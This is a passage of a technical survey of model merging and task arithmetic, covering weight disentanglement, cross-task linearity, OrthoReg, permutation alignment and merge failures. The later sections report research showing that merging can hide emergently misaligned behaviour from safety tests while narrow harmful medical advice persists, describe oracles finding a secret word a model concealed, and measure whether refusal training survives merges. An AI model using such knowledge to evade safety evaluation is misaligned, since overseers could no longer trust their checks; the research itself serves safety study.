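ξ(α_1, α_2) = E_1[dist(f(x; θ_0 + α_1τ_1), f(x; θ_0 + α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2))] + E_2[dist(f(x; θ_0 + α_2τ_2), f(x; θ_0 + α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2))]

E_1 is the average over inputs from task 1, and E_2 is the average over inputs from task 2. For classifiers, dist is 1 if the two models choose different labels and 0 if they choose the same one. If adding the digit vector changes the predicted label on 6% of cars, and adding the car vector changes the predicted label on 4% of digits, then ξ = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. ξ does not depend on the correct labels, so a model can be perfectly disentangled and still be bad at both tasks.

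The researchers computed ξ for pairs of tasks with coefficients from −3 to 3, using 2,048 test images from each dataset. In the ordinary ViT-B/32 model, the error was small near the base model and grew once both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the finding that the best coefficient is usually below 1. The region of low error was wider in larger models and wider still in linearised ones. The researchers also found a region of low error in the language model T5-base for the tasks of judging film reviews and answering science questions.

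At α_1 = α_2 = 0, every model in the formula is the base model, so ξ is zero for any network. A low error close to the base model is therefore unremarkable. Task arithmetic needs the error to stay low at coefficients large enough for the task vectors to have a useful effect.

Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, calls weight disentanglement the only condition for task arithmetic. This is true almost by definition, because the condition restates what it means for task arithmetic to work. The condition does distinguish combining tasks successfully from learning them successfully, and it gives researchers something to measure, but it doesn't explain why a network would have this property.

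### What pretraining contributes

Adding weight differences works partly because the networks are pretrained. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with randomly initialized networks of the same design. After fine-tuning, the ViT-B/32 networks averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, up from 5.3% before training. Adding the eight task vectors brought the average back down to 5.5%, so the merge lost nearly everything the networks had learned.

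Cross-terms cannot be the whole explanation for why adding task vectors fails in networks trained from random weights, even though these networks have more to learn. Linearised networks have no cross-terms by construction, however large the weight changes, and they fail too. When the researchers trained linearised networks from random weights, single-task accuracy reached 27.8%, and adding the vectors lowered it to 3.8% because each vector also changed the outputs on the other tasks' inputs. Pretraining must therefore separate the tasks as well as keep fine-tuning changes small.

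The neural tangent kernel offers a way to see this separation in a linearised model. Fine-tuning such a model on inputs x_1, …, x_n changes its output on a new input x by

β_1k(x_1, x) + … + β_nk(x_n, x)

where the numbers β depend on the training. If the kernel is near zero between every satellite photograph and every car, then training on satellite photographs can hardly affect cars. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put this in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are the basic patterns over inputs from which the model builds any function it can learn. They prove that task arithmetic works exactly if each task uses only patterns that are zero outside its own inputs.

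A check on CLIP used 200 images from each dataset. The patterns that the model used to classify satellite photographs were much stronger on those photographs than on cars. In a randomly initialised network, the patterns were far less concentrated. In one case that can be solved by hand, the data lie evenly around a ring and the patterns of certain untrained networks are waves that run all the way round it, so a task on one part of the ring inevitably affects the rest. Separated patterns are not always necessary, though, because patterns that extend over another task's inputs may cancel out there. The analysis also applies only to linearised models, so it explains only part of what ordinary CLIP models do.

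CLIP learns from images paired with text, and the separation might depend on that pairing. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard, 2024) compared CLIP with models pretrained on labelled images and models pretrained on images alone. All of them had a region of low disentanglement error around the base model, but it was largest for CLIP and smaller for the models pretrained on images alone.

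It is less clear how useful this is for merging. These models needed a separate final layer for each task, which the researchers trained first with the rest of the network frozen. They then fine-tuned the rest and added the resulting task vectors. The best coefficients were only 0 to 0.15. For one model pretrained on labelled pictures, the final layers alone gave an average accuracy of 80.7%, and adding the task vectors raised it to 81.7%. For a CLIP model of the same size, pretrained on the larger of two datasets, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 89.6%. DINO, one of the models pretrained only on pictures, did best with a coefficient of zero, which means no merging. In Hazimeh and colleagues' experiments, every kind of pretraining produced low disentanglement error, but often only for changes too small to improve accuracy much.

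### Cross-task linearity

Another line of work looks at what happens inside the merged network. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared the features of merged and unmerged models, meaning the activations at each layer. They took two models fine-tuned from the same base on different tasks, with weights θ_i and θ_j, and found that at each layer ℓ they examined

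f_ℓ(αθ_i + (1 − α)θ_j) ≈ αf_ℓ(θ_i) + (1 − α)f_ℓ(θ_j)

They call this cross-task linearity, meaning that averaging the weights of two models gives roughly the average of their features. They checked the direction and length of the features in small image networks, CLIP models and T5 language models. As a control, they confirmed that the two fine-tuned models' features were not nearly identical to begin with, since the result would be trivial if they were.

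The same relation covers task addition. The merged model θ_0 + λ(τ_i + τ_j) lies halfway between θ_0 + 2λτ_i and θ_0 + 2λτ_j, so its features should be about the average of the features of those two models, each with one task vector at double strength. For subtraction, the base model lies halfway between θ_0 + λτ and θ_0 − λτ, so subtracting a task vector should remove from the features roughly what adding it would put in.

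Zhou and colleagues also tested whether adding features is enough to combine skills. They averaged the features that two fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models computed at the ninth block, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the base model. This hybrid could do both tasks, while features from either model alone worked for only one. In a similar experiment with ViT-L/14, subtracting the feature change for a task sharply reduced accuracy on that task and barely changed accuracy on the control task.

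The cross-task linearity that Zhou and colleagues found must be approximate, as they acknowledge. If it were exact, it would contradict the test by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. A network that was exactly linear along the line from θ_0 − τ to θ_0 + τ would match its straight-line approximation everywhere on that line, so linearising CLIP would not have lowered its accuracy.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' test is also more demanding, because they extrapolated from the base model, while Zhou and colleagues interpolated between finished models. Suppose an output changes by cs² as the coefficient s goes from 0 to 1. The slope at the base model is zero, so the first-order Taylor expansion predicts no change at s = 1, and the error is c. Averaging the outputs at the two ends predicts a change of c/2 at the midpoint, where the true change is c/4, so the error is only c/4. A moderately curved network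 can therefore do badly on the extrapolation test even if it does well on the interpolation test.

Zhou and colleagues derive a bound on the interpolation error for a single output:

error ≤ ½ α(1 − α) λ_max · ‖θ_i − θ_j‖² + higher-order terms

Here λ_max is an upper limit on the curvature of the output at the base model. At α = ½, the main term is λ_max/8 times the squared distance, which has the same form as the bound on the loss of an averaged model. In the example f = a·b·x with x = 1 and both changes equal to 0.1, the two double-strength models have weights (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2). The squared distance between them is 0.08 and λ_max is 1, so the bound is 0.01, which is exactly the cross-term. Pretraining could make the error small by flattening the function around the base model, by reducing how far fine-tuning has to move the weights, or both.

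In experiments on small image networks, features combined more linearly after more passes through the pretraining data and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data. The length of fine-tuning had less effect, and making the two fine-tuning tasks more alike had almost no effect.

Cross-task linearity mainly concerns whether effects add up. Zhou and colleagues prove that when it holds, a merged model's output can be written as a sum of parts, one for each task vector and one for the base model. They call this a relaxed version of weight disentanglement, and it is considerably weaker, because the proof does not require a task's part to be zero on other tasks' inputs. The proof also relies on an unproved conjecture that the property carries over from one pair of models to the next, and the coefficients it allows shrink as the number of tasks grows. They left large language models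 for future work, and others have since measured cross-terms inside those models.

### Task vectors as accumulated gradients

The link between adding vectors and training on several tasks at once is clearest for very short fine-tuning. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two tasks' losses at the base model, and let η be the step size. After a single step on each task separately,

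τ_A + τ_B = −ηg_A − ηg_B = −η(g_A + g_B)

Adding two one-step task vectors gives the same update as one step of joint training on the sum of the two losses. Subtracting a one-step task vector is the same as taking one step of gradient ascent on that task's loss.

The two procedures diverge at the second step. In joint training, the gradient for task A is computed at a point that task B has already helped to move. In separate training, it is not. For two small steps, the difference works out to

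joint change − (τ_A + τ_B) ≈ η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A)

where H_A and H_B describe how each task's gradient changes as the weights move. The difference is small if moving the weights for task B barely alters what task A needs. Otherwise, the merge lacks a correction that joint training would have made. This offers one way to understand why the eight-task merges of Ilharco and colleagues came close to joint training without matching it.

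Real fine-tuning takes many more steps. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used 2,000, with AdamW, a training method that rescales the change to each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. A finished task vector is therefore a sum of many rescaled gradients, computed at different weight values. The one-step identity explains why addition should work at all, but it can't guarantee how well addition works after thousands of steps.

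### Task-feature specialisation

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose a cause for the separation between tasks. They begin by assuming the linear regime. Task j's vector then leaves the outputs on task t's inputs unchanged if

τ_j · J(x) = 0 for every x in D_t

where J(x) is another name for the gradient ∇f(x; θ_0). The task vector may change any weights it likes, as long as its total effect on the other task's outputs is zero. In the network f = a·b·x, J(x) is (x, x) at the base model, and the vector for task B is (0, ε). Their product is εx, so the condition fails on every input except zero, however small ε is. In the network a·x_1 + b·x_2, the gradient for a car is (x_1, 0), and the product with the digit vector is zero.

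Liu and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks satisfy the condition by using different features for different tasks. They call this task-feature specialisation. Each column w_k of a layer's weight matrix computes one feature, and the set I_t contains the features that affect the output on task t's inputs. Specialisation means that I_t and I_j have no features in common when t and j are different tasks.

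The proof goes column by column. If feature k matters for task j, it does not matter for task t, so the gradient of the output with respect to w_k is near zero on task t's inputs. If feature k does not matter for task j, fine-tuning on task j barely changes w_k, so that part of τ_j is near zero. In both cases the product of the gradient and that part of τ_j is near zero, and so is the sum over the columns.

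Of these theories, this one comes closest to explaining why merging works, but it has several weaknesses. The proof assumes the linearity that was insufficient to explain ordinary task arithmetic in the 2023 experiments. It also assumes that a weight with a small gradient changes little, but AdamW's rescaling can turn small, steady gradients into sizeable steps. Liu and colleagues say that full specialisation rarely holds, since tasks often share features. They do not identify the features that CLIP uses for cars or digits, so it is debatable whether the theory counts as mechanistic understanding.

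Their evidence for specialisation is indirect. They derive that in a specialised network, weight columns that serve different tasks should be at right angles to one another. In a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/16, they find that the angles between columns cluster sharply around 90 degrees. Random columns would also do this, because the model is 768 units wide and the angle between two random vectors with 768 entries typically differs from 90 degrees by only about two degrees. Without a comparison with random weights, the clustering is not evidence that CLIP has specialised features.

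### Do right angles explain it?

The same problem affects a more popular explanation. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that task vectors combine well because they are nearly orthogonal, or at right angles. On this view, each task has its own direction and so does not interfere with the others.

However, nearly all pairs of directions are close to orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors with n entries is typically about 1/√n in size. With a hundred million entries, roughly the size of CLIP's smaller image networks, that is 0.0001, and the angle is within about a hundredth of a degree of 90. We would therefore expect nearly a right angle if the two vectors had nothing to do with each other. Real task vectors are less orthogonal than random ones. Liu and colleagues report high similarity between several pairs of tasks for ordinary fine-tuning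 of ViT-B/16.

Orthogonal vectors can also interfere. In f = a·b·x, the task vectors (δ, 0) and (0, ε) are orthogonal, but the cross-term is 50% of the summed effects when δ and ε are both 1, and each vector changes the output on the other task's inputs. The random vector that Ilharco and colleagues subtracted from ViT-L/14 was almost certainly close to orthogonal to every task vector, but subtracting it lowered ImageNet accuracy.

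In the linear regime, whether adding τ_j changes the outputs on another task depends on the angle between τ_j and the gradients J(x) on that task's inputs. The other task's vector is at best a summary of those gradients. Suppose task t has two inputs with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its task vector is their sum, (2, 0). The second components cancel in the sum, so the task vector is orthogonal to τ_j = (0, 1). But adding τ_j still raises the output on the first input by 1 and lowers it on the second by 1.

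Liu and colleagues close this gap by assuming that the gradients for a task all point in nearly the same direction. If so, the task vector is a good stand-in for each gradient. This is a strong assumption for classification, because training has to raise different labels' scores on different pictures.

Other theories make different assumptions about how tasks are related. According to Liu and colleagues, *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* analyses non-linear transformers and ties success to correlations between the tasks' data, while the bounds of Zeng and colleagues require nearly orthogonal task vectors. Orthogonality can be a useful assumption in such a proof, but an engineer who merely observes it in two real task vectors learns little about whether the merge will work.

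### Enforcing orthogonality with OrthoReg

A stronger test is to make task vectors more orthogonal and see whether merging improves. Liu and colleagues do this with OrthoReg, a penalty added to the loss during fine-tuning:

loss = task loss + λ · Σ_l ‖ΔW_lᵀΔW_l − I‖²

Here ΔW_l is the change fine-tuning makes to the weight matrix of layer l, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of each ΔW_l are orthogonal and have length 1. Each team can apply the penalty to its own model without seeing the other tasks' data or vectors.

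The penalty acts within one task vector, so it is not obvious why it should make different task vectors orthogonal to each other. Liu and colleagues' proof treats the changes for two tasks as independent random matrices with orthogonal columns, which have an expected product of zero. But independent random matrices without orthogonal columns also have an expected product of zero, and for m × d matrices the typical size of the cosine is 1/√(md) in both cases. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption of independence, and two models fine-tuned from the same base by the same procedure are hardly independent.

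OrthoReg nevertheless improved the merged models. In the addition results below, the single-task accuracies are again estimates, obtained by dividing accuracy by normalised accuracy.

| Model and fine-tuning | Merged accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Estimated single-task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32, ordinary | 70.3% | 77.6% | 91% |
| ViT-B/32, with OrthoReg | 73.4% | 93.9% | 78% |
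| ViT-L/14, ordinary | 84.1% | 89.2% | 94% |
| ViT-L/14, with OrthoReg | 88.2% | 100.1% | 88% |

The merged ViT-L/14 model was about as accurate as the eight separate models trained with the penalty, so Liu and colleagues reasonably interpret the normalised accuracy of 100% as a sign of almost no interference. But those separate models were less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned ones, by about 6 points for ViT-L/14 and 13 for ViT-B/32, so someone who needs only one of the tasks would do better without OrthoReg. The gain in merged accuracy, 3 to 4 points, is a better measure of OrthoReg's practical benefit.

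The penalty also made subtraction more selective. In ViT-B/32, subtraction reduced target accuracy to 18.6% with the penalty and 25.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, while ImageNet accuracy was about the same. Training ViT-L/14 on car models took 177 minutes with OrthoReg, 158 without it and 281 in linearised form. OrthoReg thus improved merging with less training time than linearisation, and its merged ViT-L/14 model was also more accurate, at 88.2% against 86.2%.

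Task vectors trained with OrthoReg were visibly more orthogonal to one another, as the theory predicts. But the penalty changes the lengths of the columns as well as the angles between them, and it limits how well each model learns its task. Any of these could have helped the merge. An experiment that controlled the lengths but left the angles free would help separate these effects.

The adapter results suggest that the benefit also depends on which layers are changed. When the researchers trained adapters only in the attention layers, which carry information between parts of an image, OrthoReg raised the merged model's accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. When they trained adapters only in the other main layers, which process each part separately, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that those layers hold less task-specific information, and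 that forcing their changes to be orthogonal may interfere with features the tasks could usefully share.

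## When do merges fail?

Merges fail for several reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another. The models may have started from different weights or trained for too long. Some sets of tasks merge badly even when the models share a base. A merged model can also lack an ability even when its task vectors don't conflict, because none of the models being merged had it or only one did.

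### Models that started from different weights

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a useless average. Suppose each has two hidden neurons, and relu(z) means z when z is positive and 0 otherwise:

network A: 1 · relu(1 · x) − 1 · relu(−1 · x)

network B: −1 · relu(−1 · x) + 1 · relu(1 · x)

Networks A and B both output x for every input x. In A, the first neuron has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the networks position by position sets every weight to 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. Swapping B's neurons before averaging makes the two networks identical, so their average also outputs x.

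This freedom to reorder neurons is called permutation symmetry. Let W_1 be the weights into a hidden layer, W_2 the weights out of it, and P a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

W_1′ = P W_1 and W_2′ = W_2 Pᵀ

give the same network, because Pᵀ undoes the reordering. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings. Training from random weights ends in one of them by chance.

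In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) look for the ordering of model B's neurons that best matches model A. Their fastest method maximises the dot product of the two models' weights, which is the same as minimising the distance between them. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is intractable, but finding it for one layer while the others stay fixed is a standard problem with a quick exact solution. The method therefore reorders one layer at a time, repeating until nothing changes. It takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no data. A second method matches neurons by their activations on training examples, and a third, much slower one learns the ordering by training.

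After this matching, two separately trained networks for handwritten digits had no barrier between them. Two ResNet image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, also had no barrier when they were much wider than usual, but one remained at the standard width. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet model was too narrow, but they accept that separately trained networks may differ by more than a reordering. They also built a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, although ordinary training does not seem to produce such pairs.

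In one practical test, merging two networks trained on differently skewed halves of a photograph collection produced a network with lower test loss than either, but not higher accuracy. A network trained on all the data did better than the merged one. Matching becomes harder with more than two models. The original method aligns each model to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average is itself an unaligned merge and probably a bad network. That paper's method instead merges models in pairs, then merges the results in pairs.

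Adapters have a similar problem even when the base is shared. An adapter stores its update as a product of two matrices, BA, and (−B)(−A) is the same update. Averaging the two products correctly gives BA, but averaging B with −B and A with −A gives zero. Engineers should therefore multiply out each adapter before merging, as Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) advise in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*.

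### Learning rate and length of training

A shared base helps less the further fine-tuning moves the weights away from it. This distance depends on the number of training steps and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In the two-step calculation for tasks A and B, the task vectors grow in proportion to the learning rate η, while the correction that merging leaves out grows with η². Doubling the learning rate therefore roughly doubles the error as a share of the useful change.

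Horoi and colleagues measured how the number of fine-tuning steps affects merging. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on the usual eight image tasks and T5-base on seven language tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps, then merged models trained for the same number of steps. The table gives average accuracy over the tasks.

| Models merged | Task arithmetic, 2,048 steps | Task arithmetic, best stopping point | TIES, 2,048 steps | TIES, best stopping point |
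| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, all weights trained | 69.8% | 72.7% (256 steps) | 73.8% | 75.8% (256 steps) |
| CLIP, adapters | 61.1% | 67.0% (128 steps) | 50.7% | 66.9% (128 steps) |
| T5-base, all weights trained | 70.1% | 73.7% (256 steps) | 72.2% | 75.7% (256 steps) |

The single-task models kept improving with more training while their merges got worse. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the fully fine-tuned T5 models rose from 78.2% to 81.9% on their own tasks. Merged adapters declined more, especially under TIES. But the adapter runs used learning rates five to ten times as high as those in the full fine-tuning runs, so the adapter format may not be the only cause of the larger decline.

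Plain averaging of fully trained models was the least accurate method, but it was the only one that did not get worse with longer training. A likely reason is that averaging eight models multiplies each task vector by 1/8, which is too small when the vectors are short, and longer training lengthens them.

Horoi and colleagues blame the memorisation of difficult examples. After the first hundred steps, the hardest tenth of the training images accounted for over half of the loss. To measure memorisation, the researchers trained 40 copies of each image model, leaving different examples out of each, and compared the confidence of models that had seen an example with models that had not. The difference grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048 for hard examples, and stayed at or below 0.01 for easy ones. Merging undid much of this learning. Over half of the training images misclassified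 only after merging were among the hardest 30%.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model is usually least sure of hard examples, so almost any disturbance to the weights would change its predictions on those first. Removing the hardest 1 to 10% of examples from training also made the merges worse, which complicates the explanation further. Learning hard examples must therefore also help the merge, at least early on.

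The practical advice is to stop training early, which need not reduce accuracy on the individual tasks. One rule stopped T5 training when accuracy on held-out data had not improved for 500 steps and kept the best version, which came after 485 steps on average. These models were as good on their own tasks as those trained for 2,048 steps (82.3% against 82.0%). Task arithmetic with them reached 75.0% instead of 70.1%, an advantage that could not be seen from the single-task scores.

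Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, got partly opposite results with newer language models. They trained adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety on three sizes of Qwen 3.5, and merged all five. They measured training time relative to T*, the point where each adapter's loss on held-out data was lowest. Averaging did best at or before T*, and lost 14 to 23 points by five times T*. TIES did best with adapters trained well past T*. In the largest model (four billion parameters), the mathematics score with averaging fell from 64.8% at a quarter of T* to 20.3% at five times T*, while the score with TIES rose from 60.3% to a peak of 66.7%.

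So TIES benefited from overtraining here, although it was the most easily damaged method for Horoi and colleagues' adapters. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger adapters (rank 16 instead of 8), larger models and constant learning rate may explain the difference. Horoi and colleagues had also found less damage at higher ranks. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters, and Kozodoi and colleagues ran their partly random methods only once. Training time clearly affects merging, but we can't predict from training time alone whether longer training will help or hurt.

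Stopping at T* did not guarantee a usable merge either. In the smallest Qwen model, averaging the five adapters at T* gave a mean score of 20.6% on the four tasks other than safety, compared with 26.1% for the unedited model.

### Task combinations that collapse

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, argue that some tasks do not merge well whatever the method. They fine-tuned eight base models, from T5-base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on eight language-classification tasks from GLUE. For each base, they merged all eight fine-tuned models using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, SLERP and DARE, which deletes random entries of each task vector and enlarges the rest. They also used three of these methods to merge 25 random groups of eight Mistral-7B adapters from a public collection.

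Their measure is the merging loss,

(merged model's score / single-task model's score − 1) × 100%

which is normalised accuracy minus 100%. They call a merge collapsed when it fails to preserve its ingredients' abilities, but set no threshold. In about two thirds of the 25 adapter groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its score. Only one group kept every task within 10%.

Averages over tasks hide how uneven the damage was. These are some of the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B.

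| Task | Fine-tuned alone | Averaging | TIES | DARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 90.8% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 27.0% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 86.1% | 82.5% | 62.2% | 0.0% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 88.0% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 78.9% | 19.7% | 16.9% | 43.7% |

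All five methods scored exactly 63.2% on QQP, which is about the share of QQP's question pairs that are not duplicates. The merged models were probably answering "no" every time, so a merging loss of 28% can mean that a model has lost the skill entirely. The WNLI score of 19.7% is far worse than guessing, since the task has two possible answers, and the standard validation set has only 71 examples. WNLI is therefore an odd basis for a general claim, though the adapter groups also contained tasks that lost 60 to 80%.

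Cao and colleagues tested whether the task or the method explained the losses on GLUE. They found very strong evidence for an effect of the task, with a p-value (the probability of so large an effect by chance) of about 10^−36, but no evidence for an effect of the method, with a p-value of 0.575. The finding about the method is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which DARE lost about 42% on average over the eight base models and the other methods lost 21 to 24%. *ReasonAny* (2026) also found a large difference between methods when it merged a language model specialised in reasoning with another expert. The reasoning model scored 87.23% on school mathematics problems before merging, compared with 50.42% for an averaged merge and 0.53% for a DARE merge. The data of Cao and colleagues support the narrower conclusion that the four methods other than DARE tend to fail on the same tasks.

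Their test also compares individual tasks rather than combinations of tasks. Every GLUE merge contained the same eight tasks, so the test can't show whether WNLI would do better when merged with different ones. Song and Zheng list collapse as a separate failure mode and also cite work in which the outcome depends on both the merging method and the other tasks in the merge.

The better evidence on combinations comes from merging all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B models. Cao and colleagues compared the losses with four measures of conflict between the weights, including how often two task vectors have opposite signs and the angle between them. None correlated significantly with the loss under any merging method. They then ran both models in each pair on the same few examples from every task and measured the distance between their last-layer activations. This distance correlated significantly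 with the loss for every method except DARE, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.006.

The paper calls the correlation strong but reports only p-values. With 28 pairs, those imply correlation coefficients of about 0.5 to 0.6, so hidden-state distance would account for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in loss. The best weight measure had a p-value of 0.085, which implies a coefficient of about 0.33. Hidden-state distance correlated more strongly with loss, but with only one small model and 28 overlapping pairs, the test could have missed a moderate correlation between the weight measures and loss.

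The researchers also took four groups of eight tasks and scored each task by how far its model's hidden states were from the others'. The tasks with the worst collapse had the highest scores. In one group they replaced the worst task, and the largest loss fell from about 71% to 18 or 19%. Removing a task known to lose 71% would usually help, so the researchers could have made the test fairer by choosing the replacement group before merging the first one.

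To explain the correlation, Cao and colleagues offer a theorem about hidden states. Let Δ be the largest distance between two of the fine-tuned models' hidden states, averaged over inputs in the root-mean-square sense. Then for any merged model,

largest mean squared distance to an ingredient's hidden states ≥ Δ²/4

If one model's hidden state is 0 and another's is 10 for the same input, the merged model's hidden state must be at least 5 away from one of them. The squared distance from that state is therefore at least 25, a quarter of the squared distance between the two original states. No merging method can avoid this, because a single model has only one hidden state for each input.

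In their introduction, Cao and colleagues give the minimum as Δ² · d/(2(d+1)), where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. For large d this is about Δ²/2, twice the proven minimum. But the proof shows that some merge can reach this level, not that every merge must exceed it, and the midpoint between 0 and 10 does better.

The theorem also does not fully explain collapse. It limits how closely a merge can match the fine-tuned models' hidden states, but a merge may still give the right answer without a close match, because later calculations may ignore much of the difference. The proof that some merge reaches the upper figure assumes that every weighted average of the fine-tuned models keeps the same low training loss. If that were true on all the tasks, merges would not collapse. The minimum of Δ²/4 does not need this assumption. It gives a reason to expect a merge to lose accuracy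 when hidden states differ widely, but no way to calculate how much.

### Abilities that neither ingredient has

In the failures so far, the merged model lost abilities that the original models had. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studies abilities that fine-tuning produces without training for them directly. Its first example is an activation oracle, an adapter that lets a language model read another model's activations and answer questions about them. One oracle was trained to classify activations, a second to answer questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, and a third to do both. None was trained on the test task, which was to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal.

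The jointly trained oracle found the secret word 23.7% of the time, while neither of the other two oracles exceeded 9.5%. Zhou and Rodolà merged those two in many proportions and with several methods, but the merged oracles' accuracy ranged only from 6.2% to 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's advantage over guessing on classification, a training task, but only 53% of its accuracy at finding secret words.

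Interference is an unlikely cause, because there was little ability in either parent to interfere with. Zhou and Rodolà asked instead how much of the joint oracle's weight update any weighted sum of the parents could reproduce. They chose α and β to minimise

‖ΔW_joint − αΔW_1 − βΔW_2‖²

where each ΔW is an adapter's change to the base weights. Suppose the parents' updates are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the joint update is (1, 1, 2). The best sum is (1, 1, 0). The joint update has a squared length of 6 and the sum reproduces 2 of it, or 33%. No choice of coefficients can supply the third component. For the real oracles, the parents captured 37% of the joint update's squared length in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. Giving every part of the network its own coefficients raised this only to 40% and 33%.

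A low percentage does not by itself show that the missing part contains the ability. Two training runs on the same data can also produce quite different weight updates, so a useful comparison would be how much of the joint update a second joint run could reproduce. The behavioural results are more informative. The best weighted sum scored 9.7% on secret words, and the missing part alone scored zero. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose almost linearly to 23.7% as the missing part was added back. Adding all of it back recreates the joint oracle, so the final score was guaranteed, but the steady rise suggests that the ability is spread through the missing part.

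If an ability appears only when one model learns two tasks together, an engineer who wants it may have to train a model on both tasks, because a better method for resolving conflicts between the two task vectors can't add an ability that neither vector contains.

### Why a merge can look safer than it is

Zhou and Rodolà's second example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow area, such as medicine, may also start giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They used four public adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on bad medical or risky financial advice. They mixed each one with a second adapter in the proportions 1 − λ and λ, and had another language model judge the answers.

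The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after merging, as a percentage of the expected rate. For the harmful partner, the expected rate is the weighted average of both adapters' rates. For the harmless partner, it is the original adapter's rate.

| Share of the second adapter (λ) | Qwen, harmful partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, harmful partner | Llama, harmless partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
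| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

The medical and financial adapters had learned different bad advice but shared the broad misalignment, and merging them preserved 83 to 96% of it. When a harmful adapter was merged equally with a harmless one, the misalignment almost disappeared. Much of this drop seems to come from dilution, because shrinking the harmful adapter on its own had a similar effect, as did mixing it with a random adapter of the same size. An equal merge halves the harmful update, which can reduce the behaviour by far more than half.

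The narrow harm persisted more than the broad misalignment. For the Qwen medical adapter at λ = 0.4, 37% of the bad medical advice remained, compared with 10% of the broad misalignment. Across the four adapters and seven mixing proportions, significantly more of the narrow behaviour remained in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly less in none. Most of the other six were at proportions where little had changed yet or both behaviours had nearly disappeared.

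This can mislead a safety check. Suppose an adapter gives misaligned answers to 40% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. After a merge with the retention rates above, those figures would be 4% and about 22%. Someone who tests the merged model with general questions would find it nearly clean, but more than one in five patients asking about their health would get harmful advice. The test would miss this because the merge removes more of the broad misalignment, which was the warning sign. Checking each adapter on its own training subject before merging would be safer, if the engineer knows what that subject is.

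Zhou and Rodolà found further evidence that the broad behaviour is more fragile. When they deleted random entries from a harmful adapter without merging it, the narrow behaviour survived better in all 30 comparisons. The order in which the behaviours faded did not depend on the exact cutoff score for counting an answer as misaligned, and a human agreed with the judge on 90% of 62 answers. But all these merges used adapters, and most rescaled the partner to match the harmful adapter's size. Without rescaling, the broad behaviour still faded first when the partner was a mathematics adapter, but a 10% share of a retrieval adapter was enough to remove both behaviours.

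### Does safety training survive a merge?

Most chat models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a model specialized in mathematics or code may have lost that behavior or never learned it. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that common merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. More recent results vary widely.

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged safety-trained chat models with experts and measured how often the result complied with harmful requests. Their Llama-3-8B chat model complied 21.5% of the time, the mathematics expert 42% and the code expert 61.25%. For Mistral-7B, the chat model complied 54.75% of the time and the mathematics expert 46%.

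| Models merged | Mean of the ingredients | Task arithmetic | TIES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama chat + mathematics | 31.8% | 26.5% | 35.8% |
| Llama chat + code | 41.4% | 38.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama chat + mathematics + code | 41.6% | 32.0% | 41.3% |
| Mistral chat + mathematics | 50.4% | 55.8% | 62.0% |

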